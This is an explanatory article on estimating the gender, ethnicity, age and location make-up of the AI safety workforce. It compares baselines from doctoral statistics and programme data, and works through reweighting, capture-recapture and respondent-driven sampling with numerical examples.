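CRA puts all "nonresident" students in one row, whatever their ethnicity. These students earned 962 of the 1,909 computer science doctorates in its 2025 data. Another 410 graduates had no recorded residency status or ethnicity, which leaves 537 residents, or 28%, with a known ethnicity. CRA's commentary gives 41%, which does not match its table.

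Immigration status also changes during a career. Nonresidents are 64% of new computer science doctoral graduates with a known residency status, 21% of assistant professors and 2% of full professors. A Chinese student counts as nonresident at graduation but as Asian once she has permanent residency, so a difference between the Asian shares of graduates and professors would partly reflect changes in immigration status.

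### Making a fair comparison

A good baseline matches the group under study in career stage, country mix, year and method of measurement. If women lead a quarter of the teams at a safety organisation, their share is higher than among full professors of computing but lower than among assistant professors. The fair comparison depends on how senior the team leaders are. Age comparisons also depend on career stage. The median age of new US computing doctorates was 30.8 in 2024, according to NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*. AE Studio's alignment researchers, most of them under 30, would seem unusually young compared with professors, but not compared with doctoral students.

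Country mix affects gender as well as ethnicity. From the percentages in the NCSES profile, women were about 30% of the citizens and permanent residents who earned computing doctorates and 23.5% of the visa holders. A compiler can adjust for such differences by weighting each baseline by the make-up of the group under study:

expected share = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

Each w is the proportion of the group in a category, and each b is the share of women in the baseline for that category. For a team with 80% citizens and permanent residents and 20% visa holders, the expected share of women is 0.8 × 29.6% + 0.2 × 23.5%, or 28.4%. The published average for all computing doctorates is 25.9%.

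Using comparison figures from the same year matters most when the baseline is changing quickly or comes from a small field. AE Studio's survey from spring 2024 is best compared with figures from about 2024, not 2026. For AI doctorates, averaging several years would be safer, since the share of women changed by 3 percentage points in a single year.

Differences in method can create an apparent gap where none exists. If 20% of both safety authors and graduates are women, but a name-based tool puts the share among safety authors at 24%, the authors would look more balanced than graduates who stated their own sex. Similarly, a figure of 10% women from an opt-in forum survey cannot be compared with 17% from a census without allowing for who saw the survey.

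For authors, the best baseline may come from the same source as the safety figure. A researcher could take every author from one year of a conference, separate those with safety papers from the rest, and run the same gender tool on both groups. The two figures would then match closely in stage, year and method. The tool's errors would largely cancel out if the two groups had similar names, but not if one group had a larger share of Chinese authors.

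### A baseline for programme applicants

Women were 31.3% of the applicants with a recorded gender for MATS's summer 2026 cohort. The table compares that with five baselines.

| Baseline | Women | MATS applicants compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| US doctorates in AI, 2024 | 17.3% | 14.0 points higher |
| Applications for computing doctorates, US and Canada, 2025 | 23.8% | 7.5 points higher |
| UK computing qualifications, 2024–25 | 27.9% | 3.4 points higher |
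| US doctorates in political science and government, 2024 | 41.8% | 10.5 points lower |
| All US science and engineering doctorates, 2024 | 45.6% | 14.3 points lower |

The second row is the best match for most MATS applicants. Like them, people applying for a computing doctorate want a competitive place in research training, and nobody has selected among them yet. Their country mix matters little, since women made up 24.0% of domestic applications and 23.7% of international ones. Someone who used the last row instead would conclude that MATS struggles to attract women, which is the opposite of what the second row suggests.

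A baseline from within AI can also mislead. In winter 2023–24, women were about 18% of MATS applicants, slightly more than their share of AI doctorates that year but about 6 points less than their share of doctoral applications in 2025. Women's share of computer science doctorates has been flat for five years, so the mismatch in dates probably matters less than comparing applicants with people who finished a degree.

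Even the best match, the CRA figure, needs some adjustment because each department reports the applications it receives. A person who applies to ten departments can count ten times, while MATS counts each applicant once per round. If women applied to ten departments on average and men to eight, women's 23.8% share of applications would mean they were about 20% of applicants, and MATS's lead would be larger than it looks.

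Subject mix works in the other direction, because MATS also takes people who want to work on policy. If a fifth of its applicants resembled political science graduates and the rest resembled applicants for computing doctorates, the expected share of women would be 0.8 × 23.8% + 0.2 × 41.8%, or 27.4%, still 4 percentage points below the MATS figure. If the policy group were two fifths of the pool, the expected share would be 31.0% and the gap would almost disappear. MATS could resolve this by publishing applicants' gender separately for each track.

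Gender is missing for 14% of the doctoral applications and 38% of the MATS applicants. For the whole MATS pool to be 23.8% women, only about 11% of the applicants with missing gender could be women, so missing data alone probably don't explain MATS's higher share of women.

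## Combining sources that disagree

Published figures for the share of women in and around AI safety run from about 8% to 31%.

| Source and date | Who is covered | People | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS mentors, winter 2023–24 | Established researchers who supervise fellows | 20 or 23 | About 8% |
| AE Studio's survey, spring 2024 | Alignment researchers who saw a forum post | About 125 | About 10% |
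| MATS scholars, winter 2023–24 | Newcomers with a place on the programme | 63 | 20% |
| EA Survey, 2024 | Effective altruists, most of whom don't work on AI safety | 1,916 | 26% |
| ARENA, three rounds up to summer 2026 | Participants in a technical course | 82 | 28% |
| MATS applicants, summer 2026 | People who want to enter the field | 1,373 | 31% |

Pooling everyone in the table gives about 27% women, but this is not a reliable estimate for the AI safety workforce. EA Survey respondents and MATS applicants make up 92% of the people counted, and most of them have no job in AI safety.

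### Why the gender figures differ

Seniority is the easiest cause of disagreement to isolate, because MATS published gender ratios for mentors and scholars from the same winter. The share of women was 12 percentage points lower among mentors than among scholars, but this gap is based on very few people. If 2 of 23 mentors were women, the Wilson interval for mentors runs from 2% to 27%, which includes the scholars' 20%.

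The dates of the sources also matter when combining them. Women's share of MATS applicants rose by about 14 percentage points between winter 2023–24 and summer 2026. The workforce changes more slowly than the applicant pool because it still includes people who joined years ago.

The best evidence on membership rules comes from AE Studio, which surveyed alignment researchers and other effective altruists at the same time and recruited both groups through the same two websites. Counting only men and women, women made up about 10% of the alignment researchers and 33% of the effective altruists. Seniority is unlikely to explain that gap. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, about 65% of the effective altruists had been involved for at least two years, compared with 40% of the alignment researchers.

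Nonresponse could account for about 5 more points in AE Studio's figure if women were as reluctant to reply as they were in the 2023 survey of machine learning authors. The MATS applicant figure excludes applicants with no recorded gender.

These effects overlap, so they can't be added up. For example, MATS's 2026 applicants differ from its earlier mentors in date, seniority and the rule for who is counted. But the effects are large enough that every figure in the table could be roughly right for its own group.

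### Education and location

Education figures agree better when they cover people at the same stage. Rocket, Gil and colleagues report that 13% of the 60 scholars in MATS's summer 2023 round had a PhD and 10% were studying for one, a total of 23%. The total for the next round was 28%, a difference of only three or four people. MATS's 2024 alumni survey found that 20% of respondents had a PhD. Some of the doctoral students will have graduated by then, which could explain why this figure is higher than 13%. The applicant series is harder to compare with these because its "doctoral" category may have included current students until the form changed.

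The EA Survey and the LessWrong census can be compared on location because both record where respondents live. In 2024, 34% of EA Survey respondents and 49% of LessWrong census respondents lived in the United States. The Emerging Technology Observatory's figures, 21% for the United States and 12% for China, are shares of articles and can be compared only with other article counts. Even the ratio between the United States and Britain depends on whether people or articles are counted. It is 2.5 to 1 among EA Survey respondents and 4.8 to 1 among safety articles.

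Staff lists provide a third kind of figure, based on where organisations have their headquarters. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, by McAleese, includes a technical list with under 2% of active staff in mainland China. Its non-technical list includes four organisations based there, among them Concordia AI, which together have 35 of the list's 489 FTE, or 7%. Combining the lists gives 4%, so counting policy staff more than doubles China's share.

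### Building a total from its parts

The same thing happens with gender. If a field consists of two groups with n₁ and n₂ people, and women's shares of those groups are p₁ and p₂, then

overall share = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

The table's rough sizes of 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff come from McAleese's estimates. Nobody seems to have published a reliable share of women for either group, so the shares of 15% for technical staff and 40% for non-technical staff are invented, as are the sizes in the last two rows.

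| Who counts | Technical | Non-technical | Women overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff only | 600 | 0 | 15% |
| Both groups | 600 | 500 | 26% |
| Both groups, with half the non-technical staff ruled out | 600 | 250 | 22% |
| Both groups, with twice as many technical staff | 1,200 | 500 | 22% |

If the 15% and 40% came from random samples of 200 people in each group, the margin of error for the overall 26% would be about 4 percentage points. Leaving out non-technical staff lowers the overall figure by 11 points, so the choice of whom to count affects it more than sampling error does.

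Mistakes about single organisations matter much less. McAleese lists the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 non-technical FTE, but a commenter who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks from very powerful AI. Cutting its entry to 6 FTE would lower the overall share of women from 26.4% to 26.1%.

The assumed 40% share of women among non-technical staff may be too high. In the EA Survey, women were about 40% of the men and women who chose organisational or communications work, but they were not significantly more likely than men to choose government and policy. If 30% of non-technical staff were women, the overall share would fall to 22%. Weighting by FTE will understate women's share if they are more likely than men to work part time.

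### Reweighting to known totals

A survey that reaches too many people of one kind can be adjusted if the true mix is known. Each respondent gets a weight:

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the sample

In a hypothetical survey, 160 technical and 40 non-technical staff reply. Women make up 24 of the technical respondents (15%) and 16 of the non-technical respondents (40%), so the raw share of women is 40 out of 200, or 20%. If the whole workforce is 1,100 people, 600 of them technical, each technical respondent gets a weight of 0.68 and each non-technical respondent 2.27. The adjusted share of women is 26%, the same as in the weighted sum.

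The adjustment makes the estimate less precise because it relies heavily on 40 people. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which here gives 142. The 200 replies therefore give about the same precision as 142 equally weighted ones.

Reweighting corrects an imbalance between groups but not within them. If women in technical jobs were less likely to reply than men in the same jobs, the 15% would be too low, and reweighting wouldn't correct it because every technical respondent would get the same weight. Weighting by more traits, such as age and country, helps only if those traits explain why some people reply and others don't.

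Reweighting also needs totals from another source. If the invented field really had 1,200 technical staff instead of 600, the correct answer would be 22%, and the adjusted 26% would be further off than the raw 20%. Nobody knows the AI safety workforce's true mix by type of work, country or seniority, so a survey organiser would have to take totals from another imperfect source. Using totals from the EA Survey, for instance, would make a sample of researchers look more like effective altruists. Surveying a narrower group can avoid this problem. MATS knows the cohort of every former fellow, so it could reweight an alumni survey by cohort and get a better figure for its own alumni.

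### Estimating the size of the field from two lists

Reweighting would be easier if someone knew how many researchers the existing lists miss. Capture-recapture estimates this from the overlap between two lists. The method comes from ecology, where researchers mark some animals, release them, and see how many turn up in a second catch. Apodaca, Doshi and colleagues (2019), in *Capture-Recapture Among Men Who Have Sex With Men*, applied it to two groups at high risk of HIV in 11 Ugandan towns. If the lists have n₁ and n₂ names and share m of them, the estimated population is

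N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose one list has 600 researchers, another has 900, and 200 people are on both. The first list contains 200 of the 900 people on the second, or about 22%. If it also contains 22% of the whole field, the field has 600 ÷ 0.22, or about 2,700 people. The two lists name 1,300 different people, so about 1,400 would be on neither.

Running the calculation separately for men and women gives an estimate of composition. Suppose the first list has 120 women, the second has 225, and 50 women are on both. The formula gives 540 women and 2,160 men, so women are 20% of the estimated field. Women are a higher share of the people named, 295 of 1,300 or 23%, because the lists include a larger proportion of the women than of the men.

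All of this assumes that being on one list makes a person no more likely to be on the other, which is often false for lists of AI safety researchers. Someone who reads the Effective Altruism Forum is more likely to hear about both fellowships and grants, so a list of fellows and a list of grant recipients will share more names than they would by chance, which makes m larger and N smaller.

Suppose the invented field has 5,000 people, of whom 2,700 belong to an organised community and 2,300 have no contact with it. Both lists draw only on the community. The formula still gives 2,700, which is right for the community but leaves out everyone else. Independent lists of the same sizes, drawn from all 5,000 people, would have shared about 108 names instead of 200. The usual 95% confidence interval, about 2,430 to 2,970, does not account for the people outside the community.

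Two lists compiled from tracked safety organisations and funders would overlap heavily and miss many researchers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found a link to a tracked organisation or funder in about 600 of some 2,300 papers, and the proportion was lower still in 2026. The lists would provide little information about the people who wrote the other papers. Lists of conference authors and fellowship participants would make a better pair, though they would still overlap somewhat because fellows also write conference papers.

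Errors in matching names push the estimate the other way. If a compiler misses 50 of the 200 people who appear on both lists, because of initials or changed surnames, m falls to 150 and the estimate rises to 3,600. The two errors might cancel out, but nobody could tell from the lists alone whether they do.

Moss's estimate of the size of the effective altruism community uses similar reasoning and has the same weakness, because the groups he compared with the EA Survey were closely connected to the community.

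### Sampling through personal contacts

Respondent-driven sampling is meant to reach people who are on no list. As *Respondent Driven Sampling* explains, organisers choose a few initial participants, called seeds, and give each one coupons, usually three, to pass to people they know in the target population. Organisers pay recruits for taking part and again for recruiting others. The process continues in waves until the sample is large enough. Limiting the number of coupons stops a few well-connected people from recruiting most of the sample.

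People with many contacts are still more likely to receive a coupon. The organisers therefore ask each respondent how many members of the population they know, and weight that person's answers by one divided by that number. Suppose a sample has 80 men who each know 20 other researchers and 20 women who each know 10. The men's weights add up to 80 ÷ 20 = 4 and the women's to 20 ÷ 10 = 2, so the estimated share of women is 2 out of 6, or 33%, rather than the 20% in the sample.

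Measuring the AI safety workforce closely resembles measuring American jazz musicians. Official surveys don't separate jazz musicians from other musicians, many don't belong to a union, and people disagree about what jazz is. *Changing the Beat* (Jeffri, 2003) therefore compared a random sample of union members with a respondent-driven sample, and counted anyone who said they ever played or sang jazz.

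| Trait, across three cities | Union sample | Respondent-driven sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 52 | 43 |
| Women | 15.6% | Almost 20% |
| Had health insurance | 88% | 43% |

A study based only on the union's list would have made jazz musicians as a whole look older and much better insured than they were. The gender results are less consistent. In San Francisco, women were 22% of the union sample but 15.5% of the respondent-driven one. In New York, the respondent-driven figure was 26%, which Jeffri suggests may reflect more enthusiastic recruiting by women. In Detroit, recruitment fell short of statistical standards, and the summary leaves out its results.

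Jeffri also combined the two samples in a capture-recapture estimate. In New York, 415 of 592 union members surveyed played jazz, which implied about 7,360 jazz musicians among the union's 10,499 members. The respondent-driven sample suggested that union members made up about 22% of all jazz musicians in the area, for a total of 33,003. The method does not support such a precise figure, and a stricter definition than "ever" playing jazz would have lowered it.

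The method has performed poorly when tested against known answers. McCreesh and colleagues tried it in rural Uganda on a population of 2,402 male household heads whose characteristics they already knew. *Linked Ego Networks* (2012) reports that only a third of the weighted estimates were closer to the truth than the raw percentages. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 50% to 74% of the time.

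Respondent-driven sampling also needs large samples. *HIV Research with Men who Have Sex with Men (MSM)* cites simulations on 85 known networks in which the variance was typically 5 to 10 times that of a simple random sample. At that variance, if 20% of the workforce were women, a sample of 500 would have a margin of error of about 8 to 11 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for a random sample. Researchers may not notice how imprecise their estimates are, because the usual formulas "massively" underestimate the variance, according to *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling*.

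Respondent-driven sampling can still be worth using because the alternatives can be worse. In *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, Goel and Salganik (2010) describe a Brazilian study of men who have sex with men in which the method found a much higher proportion of lower-class men than earlier samples taken at particular places and times. Researchers believed the respondent-driven result was closer to the truth.

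### Whether it would suit AI safety

AI safety researchers are partly suited to respondent-driven sampling, in which participants recruit people they know by passing on coupons. Many know one another through co-authorship, fellowships and shared offices, and organisers could send the coupons by email. A respondent at an AI company could also pass one to a colleague whose name doesn't appear on any paper or public staff page.

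The network's shape is a bigger difficulty. *Viability of Web-Based Respondent-Driven Sampling* lists the method's assumptions, which include a connected network and respondents who recruit at random from the people they know. If respondents rarely pass coupons between two groups, the result depends heavily on which group the seeds came from, a problem that *Respondent-driven sampling bias induced by clustering and community structure in social networks* (2015) addresses. Safety and ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own groups. Links between Berkeley non-profits and Chinese university groups may be even rarer than links between safety and ethics researchers, and a chain that started in Berkeley might never reach Beijing.

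The weights would be unreliable too, because "How many AI safety researchers do you know?" has no clear answer when people disagree about who is one. An engineer at a large company might say 5 or 200. The method also assumes that a person could be drawn more than once, which does little harm when the sample is a tiny part of the population but would matter more for a sample of 500 from a field of a few thousand. Payment could cause further bias, since $50 would attract students more than well-paid company researchers.

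A field with partial lists can use referrals to check them, much as Jeffri did. An organiser could draw a random sample from a combined list of authors, staff and fellows, then ask each respondent to pass the survey to three colleagues, including at least one outside their own organisation. If, for example, the list had 2,000 people and 40% of the colleagues who replied were already on it, the estimated size of the field would be about 5,000. The true number would probably be higher, because colleagues of listed researchers are more likely to be listed themselves. But replies from the other 60% would show how unlisted researchers differ from listed ones in gender, country and background.
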